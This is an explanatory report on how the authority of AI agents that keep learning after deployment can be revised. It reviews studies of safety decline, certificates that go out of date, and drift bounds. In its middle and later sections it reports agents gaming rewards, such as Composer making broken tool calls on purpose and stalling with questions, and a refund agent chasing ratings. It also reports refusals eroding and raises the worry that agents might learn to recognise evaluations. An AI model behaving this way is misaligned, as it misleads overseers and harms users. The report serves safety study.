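# How to revise the authority of AI agents that keep learning after deployment

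## What it means to authorise an agent that keeps changing

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned policy, that acts on outside systems for someone: it edits files, runs programs, sends messages or places orders. The model works within a harness, which consists of the instructions, memory, tools, workflow code and subagents (other models that handle parts of a job) that shape its actions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the model and harness together as what a user authorises, because a rule about the model alone would miss changes to the parts of the harness that select and carry out its actions.

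Authorising an agent means deciding which effects it may bring about. Usually somebody tests the agent first and gives it permissions based on the result. This works as long as the agent stays the same after the test. If it keeps learning, the test result describes an earlier version, and the later version keeps the permissions without anyone having decided that it should.

### Learning after the test

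The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes four steps in the usual life of a language model: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer then stops adjusting the weights, evaluators test the model, and the developer releases it with the same weights. Users who later praise or scold the model do not change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls this a good thing for now, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training.

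Freezing a model lets a test result hold from one day to the next. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, states the principle in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

Continual learning turns deployment into a loop. The agent does a task, receives feedback, changes permanently in some way, and takes the next task. Evaluation can be part of this loop, but each result then covers only one turn of it. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, as quoted in Transformer, said that machine learning students are taught to regard mixing training with testing as "almost a sin". Models that learn in use do mix them, and she warned that earlier safety tests might then no longer be valid. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at the 2025 CoLLAS conference, raised a related concern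 about alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, because many existing techniques assume a single static base model.

An AI product can change even if its model learns nothing in use. Developers disclose little about how often they alter the model behind a product name, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative remarks. Customers also swap models quickly. Vercel, whose gateway passes software teams' requests to many different models, puts the half-life of a model in its own traffic at about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). When customers swap models, somebody chooses the new model, which has its own name, whereas learning from use changes a model in small steps under the same name, often without anyone choosing the particular step.

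### The coding agent, an invented example

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent. The agent is allowed to edit files in one repository, run the tests, and push its work to development branches, which are separate copies of the code for unfinished work. It isn't allowed to deploy code, meaning release it to the service that customers use.

Before the company gave these permissions, evaluators tested the agent on 3,000 trial tasks and saw no harmful action, such as deleting files outside the repository or leaking a password. They certified a harmful-action rate below 0.1%, a claim that requires roughly 3,000 clean trials at 95% confidence. Since then the agent has received an update every five hours. An update is one concrete change to the agent, made by its developer or by the agent itself. This pace has a precedent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and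 colleagues, reports that the developers of Composer, a coding model, could replace it with a newly trained version "as often as every five hours".

The agent can go through 33 such updates in a week. By the following Monday, the version tested in the 3,000 trials is 33 updates out of date, but the agent still has the same permissions.

### What can change, and where the change is kept

Four parts of an agent can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow. A change to each is stored in a different place, which affects who notices it and how hard it is to undo.

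A change to the weights produces a new checkpoint, a complete saved set of the model's numbers. The change affects everyone the developer serves from that checkpoint and lasts until another checkpoint replaces it. It is also the hardest kind of change to inspect, because nothing in a checkpoint states what the model has learned. New training can also damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in very small models more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that large language models still suffer from it. An update meant to improve the coding agent's Python might therefore make it less cautious than it was on the day of the test. A popular technique called low-rank adaptation keeps the change somewhat separate from the original model by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, which are stored in their own file.

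Memory consists of text or records that the harness saves outside the model and shows to it again in later sessions, without changing the model's weights. Transformer compares such a model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can form no new memories and relies on his notes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company's service for building agents stores memories as files that developers can export and manage, and agents can share what they have learned with one another. So a memory outlasts the session that produced it and can spread to agents that were never in that session. Zhang and Zhang imagine a coding agent, authorised to diagnose a failing test, that stores the output of an untrusted tool as a reusable rule. From then on, that output helps determine what the agent does with the user's permissions.

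Tools are the programs and services that the harness lets the model call, and also skills, which are routines the agent saves for reuse. Most changes to tools stay in the agent's configuration, where a reviewer can find them. But the operator of a remote tool can change the program on its own server without changing the name and description stored with the agent. In another of Zhang and Zhang's cases, the agent replaces a local test routine with one that works over a network. The step may still be labelled "run tests", but it now sends data out of the machine.

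The workflow is the order of steps, the standing instructions, the checks between steps and the division of labour, all of which persist in instruction files and code. Short edits to it can have large consequences. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that splits a job among specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. In such a system, one added line of delegation can bring in a subagent that no evaluator has seen.

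Writers disagree about what counts as continual learning. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines it as updating a model's weights from deployment. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also counts memories and revised instructions, if the improvement lasts. The wider definition is more useful for setting permissions, because deleting a database does the same damage whether a changed weight or a changed note caused it. This report therefore uses continual learning to mean any lasting change in an agent's weights or harness that comes from experience after deployment.

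Under the wider definition, the problem also exists whether or not agents need weight updates to learn, which is disputed. The essay sets out the optimists' case that weight updates may prove unnecessary, because a model that could hold six months of work experience in its context window (the text it can attend to at once) would learn the job without retraining. Even if they are right, the agent would still behave differently in its sixth month than on the day it was tested.

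### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang distinguish three things that people conflate when they talk about what an agent "can do". Deployment, the one step the coding agent is forbidden to take, illustrates all three.

Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. The coding agent has read the company's release scripts, so it can work out how to deploy. Affordance is what the harness lets the agent attempt. The agent has a terminal for running tests, and that terminal also accepts deployment commands. Authority is the set of effects that the surrounding system permits. In this case, the deployment server checks the agent's credentials and rejects the command.

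Learning can raise the first two without changing the third. A better-trained model plans better and a new tool widens what it can attempt, but the server still rejects its deployment requests as long as the agent cannot change the server's rules. Suppose instead that the company had mistakenly given the agent credentials that allow deployment, but its original harness had no command that could reach the server. None of the 3,000 trials would have revealed the mistake. The first update to add such a command would expose it, even though nobody had changed a permission.

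Good performance is evidence that an agent is likely to use its authority effectively, but it does not settle how much authority the agent should have. As Zhang and Zhang argue, it does not establish that the agent resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it reads), or that a new tool stays within the limits of the old one.

### Grants and certificates

A grant is a specific act of giving authority to an agent, together with its conditions. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user issues the grant, which fixes three things at that moment: the authority ceiling *B*, which is the full set of effects that could ever become available under the grant; the authority active at the start, *P*₀, which must lie inside the ceiling (*P*₀ ⊆ *B*); and a list of the kinds of change after which the grant may remain in force.

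For the coding agent, *B* contains editing files in the repository, running tests and pushing to development branches. The company enabled all three at once, though it could have withheld pushing until it had seen some of the agent's work. Deployment lies outside *B*, so the company would have to issue a new grant to allow it, however well the agent behaves under this one. Zhang and Zhang present this as a formal model and say they have not measured how often real agents outgrow their permissions.

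Consumer products already contain something like a grant of authority. OpenAI's Dots are agents that run continuously in the background, and their owners can specify which actions a Dot may perform alone, which need approval and which it may never take (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*, 2026). At a company, an administrator must first enable the feature, so the user's grant depends on one from the employer. As Digital Trends describes them, these rules apply to actions and don't refer to versions of the Dot. But OpenAI says a Dot also learns from its user's feedback (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s Dots explained*), so a rule written in the first week would still apply in the tenth, after the Dot has changed.

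A certificate is a recorded claim, backed by evidence, that a stated version of an agent meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. The coding agent's certificate covers the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow on the day of the trials. The requirement is the rate below 0.1%, and the conditions are the kinds of task and repository the evaluators used. A certificate gives the issuer of a grant a reason to confer authority, but does not confer any itself. Agents that keep changing are difficult to authorise because a certificate applies to one version, whereas a grant in practice tends to follow a name, an account or a login session.

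Who issues certificates is much less settled than who issues grants. The developer may test its own model, as Composer's developer does before each release. A customer or an outside auditor may also test it. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform on which companies build and run agents, offers customers evaluations that set baselines for quality, safety, delay and cost, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*. The result can serve as a certificate even if nobody calls it one. The choice of issuer matters more when the agent learns because, as Zhang and Zhang point out, the session that would gain from wider authority often produces the test results and success records used to justify it. They hold that such evidence can help to allocate authority beneath the ceiling, but that a tighter security guarantee needs something the agent cannot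 produce itself, such as an independent evaluator's finding or a fresh human signature.

### How far learning from use had spread by late 2026

Commercial agents already learn through memory and revised instructions. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups with some version of the learning loop at the core of their business, and expects many other teams to adopt the cheaper methods without calling them continual learning. In May 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory between them. Developers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or wait for human review. Anthropic says completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests run by the legal AI company Harvey. Foundry's loop, which Microsoft extended in November, lets experts rate and comment on records of an agent's work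 and uses their judgments to improve the agent. Each improved version then becomes the baseline for the next. This is a sensible way to raise quality, but it doesn't show how far the agent has moved from the version that somebody first approved.

Lasting changes to the weights are much rarer. The clearest case is Composer, a specialised coding model. SpaceX has since taken over its maker, Cursor, and merged the product into Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Foundry now lets customers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train supported models on their own organisation's data, so a company can choose to change weights after deployment. Radical Ventures claims that the AI company Writer has models that periodically incorporate recent insights into their weights,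 but Radical is an investor in Writer, so the claim is weak evidence without independent support.

Research has gone further than the products, though not as far as some headlines suggest. In a preprint of 16 November, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but each session started again from the original weights. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model produced by self-editing.

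As of early December 2026, no general-purpose model appears from the public record to update its weights through ordinary use. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during the year, but no product on public sale clearly shows that it has been. Developers disclose little about their updates, so the public record is only weak evidence that no such model exists. Gradient Flow guesses that weight-level learning will take hold first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. Coding fits that description well because an agent can learn from whether programs compile, whether tests pass, and whether developers keep or rewrite its edits.

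## How behaviour shifts as agents learn

Most measurements of how agents change as they learn come from laboratories. Researchers typically test an agent for safety, let it learn from a series of tasks, and repeat the test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. They call learning that leads to unintended harm "misevolution".

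Most of these experiments report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent declines, or an attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that it carries out. The hypothetical coding agent's certificate instead covers harmful actions during ordinary programming. An agent could become much more likely to write malware on request without deleting any more files in normal use. The figures below therefore can't be converted into a new harmful-action rate, but they show whether learning changes safety behaviour, and in which direction.

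### Weights

In self-training, a model sets its own exercises, attempts them, and updates its weights from the results, without anyone selecting the training data. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding puzzles and solving them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. The drop was much larger on requests to write malware in the two models that specialised in code, whose refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Safety declined even where the self-generated exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

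SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains itself on tasks of increasing difficulty. In 140 test cases, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% before this training to 55.3% afterwards. For example, it had refused to edit a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but after training it opened the editing program and began. Among the ten test categories, the unsafe rate rose most for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%. It fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in the category involving reCAPTCHA tests (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors). The categories averaged 14 cases each, so these category figures are imprecise.

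Several of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which have not had the safety training a product normally gets, so they had less safe behaviour to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports larger losses in models that started out well behaved. Three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first and about 70–75% after 500 steps of self-training under either of two methods.

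Safety training can restore some of the safety a model loses during self-training, but so far not all of it. Shao and colleagues gave a short round of it to one self-trained Absolute-Zero model, which raised the model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% measured before self-training.

### Memory

Memory can change an agent's behaviour just as much, even when its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent is a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts and reads them before the next job. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, for three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then gave it 160 instructions to write malicious code. Without the memory, the agent refused 99.4% of them, and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. With the memory, it refused 54.4%, and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time. In the remaining quarter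 of cases, it neither refused nor fully succeeded.

In this comparison, the prompt without memory was a single sentence, while the prompt with memory contained pages of strategies and an instruction to learn from them. A longer prompt alone can make a model behave worse, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from what the agent had learned.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models accumulate memories only from harmless tasks, such as using websites or moving objects around a simulated house, and then tested them on harmful tasks. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the agents began drawing on a fixed store of routines extracted from past work.

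| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
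| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 figures rose. Claude's rise on BrowserART could be due to chance, since it amounts to only six more harmful tasks out of 100. Chance is a much poorer explanation for all 21 rising, even though the models share the same test items and judge.

As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and padded the system instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART had risen from 37% to 51% with a memory that grew during use, but was 38% with the padding. Across five models and two benchmarks, the rate with padding stayed within about three points of the starting rate. The content of the memories, rather than the added length, therefore caused most of the change.

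Surprisingly, even harmless memories can make an agent less safe. Zhao and colleagues had annotators read cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to get things done, and hardly any described when to stop. In one case, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, which could start a fire. It used its notes on activating key components, locating objects and dividing a task into steps to produce a competent plan for doing so. Retrieving more memories at once made the problem worse.

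The annotators also found cases in which the memories had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. These agents had looked safe before because they were failing at the task. Such cases made up at most 17% of the cases on BrowserART but between 18% and 39% on the household benchmark, depending on the model. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore reflects greater competence rather than less caution. Whoever granted the agent its authority should care about both, because the agent may now complete harmful acts it used to fail at.

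An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of which past actions had earned good ratings. In the medical example, an agent whose record showed good ratings for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the record. Telling them to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the figure to 51.4%.

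### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. In the first, an agent might write and save a tool for unpacking archive files. In the second, it had to unpack an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. In some cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment shows that reuse is risky, but it doesn't show that learning made the agents less safe, because no agent attempted the second task without a saved tool.

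The researchers also asked agents to build new tools from 371 altered copies of public software projects, each containing hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused 7.28% of them. When explicitly told to check for safety first, it refused 69.0% but still accepted almost a third.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's behaviour with and without a saved skill, which the archive experiment does not do. In one case, close to the invented coding agent's work, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save the hook as the team's standard. A Git hook is a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Many tasks later, a user in a new session asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the code, and the agent installs the leaking hook again. Without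 the saved skill, the same request is safe.

Their benchmark has 25 sequences of such tasks. Each sequence mixes nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, then clears everything except the agent's saved skills before three final harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the final tasks. Learning improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a company that looked only at usefulness would often have approved the change. However, these agents had learned partly from an attacker, and all ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

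The workflow experiment is smaller, but its result would be the hardest for a reviewer to foresee. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the highest-scoring sequence of steps, to improve an agent on ordinary coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three separate attempts and selected one of the answers, which doesn't look dangerous on paper. But on requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case it rejected a harmless simulation and chose code that really contacted an attacker's server.

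### Gradual and sudden decline

Shao and colleagues also tracked the decline over time. They ran Absolute-Zero's self-training on two models for 200 steps, testing safety every 10 steps, and found that it gradually declined throughout. To study memory, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, between those rounds the agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

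If an agent declines gradually, a tester sees several falling results before it crosses a limit, so somebody can act in time. A sudden decline comes without warning, even the day after a good result. If the refund agent had been tested every 50 rounds, it would have passed at round 50 and then served customers badly for at least 40 rounds before the next test. For the coding agent, one bad note saved on a Monday could affect a week's work. Reviewing each new memory as the agent saves it could catch what a weekly test misses, if the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

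These results don't establish that weights always change slowly and memory suddenly. The collapse comes from one reported run with ten queries per test, where a single answer moves the result by ten points. The self-training curves were smoothed, which would blur any sudden step. Other experiments found that both changed fastest early on. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, the models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and much less in the next 300. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with memory, where attack success rose sharply early on and then levelled off without recovering. In their longest run, it rose slowly from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. If early losses are typical, a test result goes out of date fastest just after an agent starts to learn.

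Another problem with the refund experiment is that AI models played both the customer and the evaluator who scored the agent. The evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues print for these simulations was written for a sales conversation, and it tells the evaluator to give a high score only if the representative lies about the product. If the refund run used similar scoring, it shows how quickly an agent adapts to corrupt feedback, but it is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary customers.

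### Composer: learning from real users

Composer, the coding model whose five-hour pace the invented agent borrows, learned from actual customers. Its developer, Cursor, had first tried the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

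0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns to keep quiet when a suggestion would probably fail. By the company's figures, the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer's training loop, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Composer's developer converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs evaluations on the new checkpoint, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regression. Speed matters because learning works best when the data come from the same version that is being trained, and older data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A lengthy approval process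 would therefore make the learning worse, which gives a developer a reason to keep the checks short.

In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The company itself reported these figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and none of them measures harm.

The model also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. At first, the company discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a garbled request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer's actual reward isn't public, but under Tab's simplified numbers, a genuine attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, while a discarded example is worth zero. The zero was intended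 to let Tab abstain, but for Composer it was a loophole, which the company closed by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it incurred no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking questions is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop, and the rate of editing began to fall steeply. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A test for harmful actions would not have detected the problem, because an agent that makes fewer edits also breaks less code. The invented coding agent could likewise become useless while keeping its harmful-action rate below 0.1%.

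Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide with real users than on a benchmark, because people who are trying to get work done complain, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is persuasive for exploits that annoy the user, but less so for those the user likes, such as an undeserved refund or a quick fix that skips a security check, because the user has no reason to complain when someone else is harmed.

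### How far the evidence reaches

Newer work has found the same pattern as the laboratory results. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for not tracing individual failures to particular updates. Their benchmark compares each learning agent with an otherwise identical one that does not learn, in a simulated personal assistant's job with email, calendars and financial records. They tested more recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna). The learning agents usually completed more tasks, but for every model and every kind of update tested, they also produced safety failures that the matching agents without learning avoided.

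SEABench selects safety tests that the non-learning agent passes, then rewrites the tasks up to five times in search of a case where the learning agent fails. Like red-teaming, this can show that a failure exists, but the resulting failure rates don't estimate how often such failures happen.

Models also do most of the judging. In SEABench, Kimi K2.5 scores every agent, including those that run on Kimi K2.5. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o, though they report that its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. In the best check, by Mao and colleagues, an independent model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 93.56% of 450 records of agents' work, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but they could easily shift an individual result by a few points.

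The test settings are a more serious limitation. Many of the tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the users, websites and households are simulations. Few of the agents had the permission checks and human reviewers that a careful company would add. No published study measures how often agents in real use become more harmful as they learn. Cursor's account comes closest, but it describes exploits without reporting how often any of them hurt a customer. The experiments justify doubting an old test result after an agent has learned, but a company can't use them to work out how many updates its own agent can safely undergo.

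### When learning makes an agent safer

Learning need not make agents less safe, and a few results suggest it can make them safer. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites EchoSafe, a system for models that handle images as well as text. EchoSafe stores reflections on earlier situations and uses them to adapt its safety decisions to the context. The survey presents this as evidence that memory can support safety, but cautions that it is not a general guarantee for agents with text memories.

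The shift in behaviour seems to depend on what the agent remembers. In one version of their experiment, Zhao and colleagues also gave agents 50 harmful tasks and controlled which outcomes entered the memory. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agents steadily less safe. Memories of refusing them largely curbed the rise in attack success, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they began to refuse those too. A mixture of both produced results in between.

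Filtering what an agent saves can reduce the harm with less loss of usefulness. Mao and colleagues added a check that strips unsafe steps from each skill when the agent saves it and ranks skills by risk when the agent looks one up. Harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The filter sometimes removed steps that later harmless tasks needed, so they built a gentler version that first replays a few harmless tasks to see whether the repaired skill still works. This version kept usefulness in the final tasks within 1.3 points of unfiltered learning and cut harm by 16.0 points, slightly less than the stricter filter.

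## Why a certificate stops describing the agent

A week after its trials, the hypothetical coding agent has been updated 33 times, so its certificate describes software that the company no longer runs. The certificate would still pass the usual document checks, because the evaluators' signature is genuine, nobody has altered the file, and the expiry date is months away.

The distinction at work here comes from Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes a system for adjusting an agent's authority as the evidence about it changes. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and unexpired. It is applicable if it describes the system now running, under the conditions that now hold. It can support a permission only if it is both:

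usable(*e*, *t*) = valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *e* is the piece of evidence and *X*ₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*.

A program can check a certificate's validity using only the certificate and a clock. To check its applicability, someone has to know what the evaluators tested, what is running now, and which differences between the two matter. When the evidence stops applying, the company no longer has grounds for the claim it was relying on. It's still true that the agent passed, and the agent hasn't necessarily become dangerous.

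### Three ways a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues this using CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and follows standard guidelines for secure code. Over the next six months, nobody attacks it and no developer tries to change how safe it is.

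The agent may still gain abilities. For example, if security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, it may learn from those conversations and become better at exploiting software than the evaluators found it to be. The Initiative calls this capability drift.

The agent's refusals may also weaken. Some users object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction is usually rewarded for giving in, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less.

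Finally, the agent may learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write formally and probe systematically, and an agent that notices this could behave more cautiously with them than with its users. A new test would correct a result that capability drift or eroded refusals had made wrong, but if the agent recognises tests, the new result is wrong too. More frequent testing could make the problem worse, since an agent that learns from all its interactions also learns from its evaluations. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping test sessions out of the training data.

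The post makes an argument but reports no experiments, so the three routes need separate evidence. Erosion of refusals has the most support, from Shao and colleagues' self-trained models. Some of Zhao and colleagues' agents showed capability drift. Neither group showed an agent learning during use to recognise a test, so for now that route is only a reasonable worry.

The Initiative sets memory aside because a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good reason to think memory is easier to repair, but a change in memory can still make a certificate inaccurate, since memory alone made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe.

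Continual learning also makes it unclear when a new version begins. The Initiative finds no natural boundary, whether after a million interactions or ten million. One of its proposals is a drift bound, which would require the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the one evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it moved further. The Initiative says no mature method for doing this exists. Elementary probability shows what such a method would look like and why it is hard to build.

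### How a guarantee weakens

Call everything that the agent reads, writes and does during one task a trajectory. On the day of the trials, the agent produced trajectories with some probability distribution *P*. Now it produces them with another, *Q*. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event *A*:

*d* = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|, taken over all events *A*.

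It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. One such event is that the task includes a harmful action. If the certificate limits the probability of that event to ε, then

*Q*(harm) ≤ *P*(harm) + *d* ≤ ε + *d*.

*PACT* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects safely, relies on the same property to limit how much a training step can change a robot's behaviour.

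Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from the first version to the last is no greater than the sum of the steps between them. After *n* updates with shifts *d*₁ to *dₙ*, the limit is therefore

ε + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*.

For the coding agent, ε is 0.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that each update shifts its trajectories by at most 0.01%. Jackson and colleagues give no comparable figure for Composer. At one update every five hours, the agent receives ten updates in 50 hours, and the limit rises to 0.1% + 10 × 0.01% = 0.2%, twice what the evaluators certified. After a week and 33 updates, the limit is 0.43%.

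A stricter initial test extends the certificate only a little, because the size of each shift matters more than the agent's starting rate of harm. If the company can tolerate a rate of 0.2%, its first certificate lasts 50 hours. Doubling the trials to about 6,000, again with no harmful action, would certify a rate below 0.05%, and the certificate would then last 15 updates, or 75 hours. Even a certificate based on proof that the original agent never caused harm would last only 100 hours.

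Long tasks make matters worse. A developer might be able to show that, whatever has happened so far in a task, the probabilities of the agent's next action have moved by at most η. Imagine running the old and new versions side by side on the same task, matching their random choices as closely as possible. At each action they part with probability at most η. The probability that they have parted by the end of *T* actions is then at most

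1 − (1 − η)^*T* ≤ *T*η.

If η is 0.01% and a task takes 50 actions, a single update may shift whole trajectories by up to 0.5%, five times the certified rate. To hold the trajectory shift to 0.01%, the company would have to hold the shift in each action to 0.0002%. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, divides its error in the same way. To predict, within a given margin, the chance of an unsafe event over many steps, it requires a model of the environment whose error at each step is at most that margin divided by the number of steps.

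### Why the shift is hard to measure

The limit ε + *d* assumes the worst case, in which all the probability that moved has moved towards harm. Adding up the shifts also assumes that no update reverses an earlier one. An update that only changed how the agent names its variables would alter almost every trajectory, so *d* would be close to 1 and the limit close to 100%, even though the agent was just as safe as before.

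If the company ignores such differences by sorting trajectories only into harmful and harmless, *d* is just the change in the rate of harm, and measuring it means repeating the original test. A practical measure has to use categories finer than harmful and harmless but coarser than the exact wording.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how updates change a model's decisions. Usama and Qadir gave a model the same inputs before and after an update and counted how often its answer changed, a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They tested models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, mostly on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. One update, meant to improve the medical answers of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, changed 22.1% of its decisions on medical questions and 9.9% of its decisions on everything else.

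Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of those decisions switched between right and wrong, which a company that watched only accuracy would have missed. Across the updates that taught a subject or a company policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the area the update was meant to affect, so a developer's description of an update is a poor guide to what it changes.

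These shifts are hundreds of times larger than the 0.01% in the example, but they come from training on thousands of examples for a specific purpose. Five hours of learning from users might move a model much less. Yet a shift as small as 0.01% would be nearly impossible to confirm. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its inputs batched differently, which slightly alters rounding, 0.7% to 0.9% of its decisions changed. On open-ended chat, the same change in batching altered the substance of 11% to 21% of the answers. A coding agent's work is closer to chat than to multiple choice, so this noise could easily hide a real shift.

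Even without noise, the measurement would take too much testing. To show with 95% confidence that two versions differ on at most 0.01% of tasks, the company would have to run both on about 30,000 tasks and find no difference. The original certificate took 3,000 trials, so certifying every new version from scratch would take less testing.

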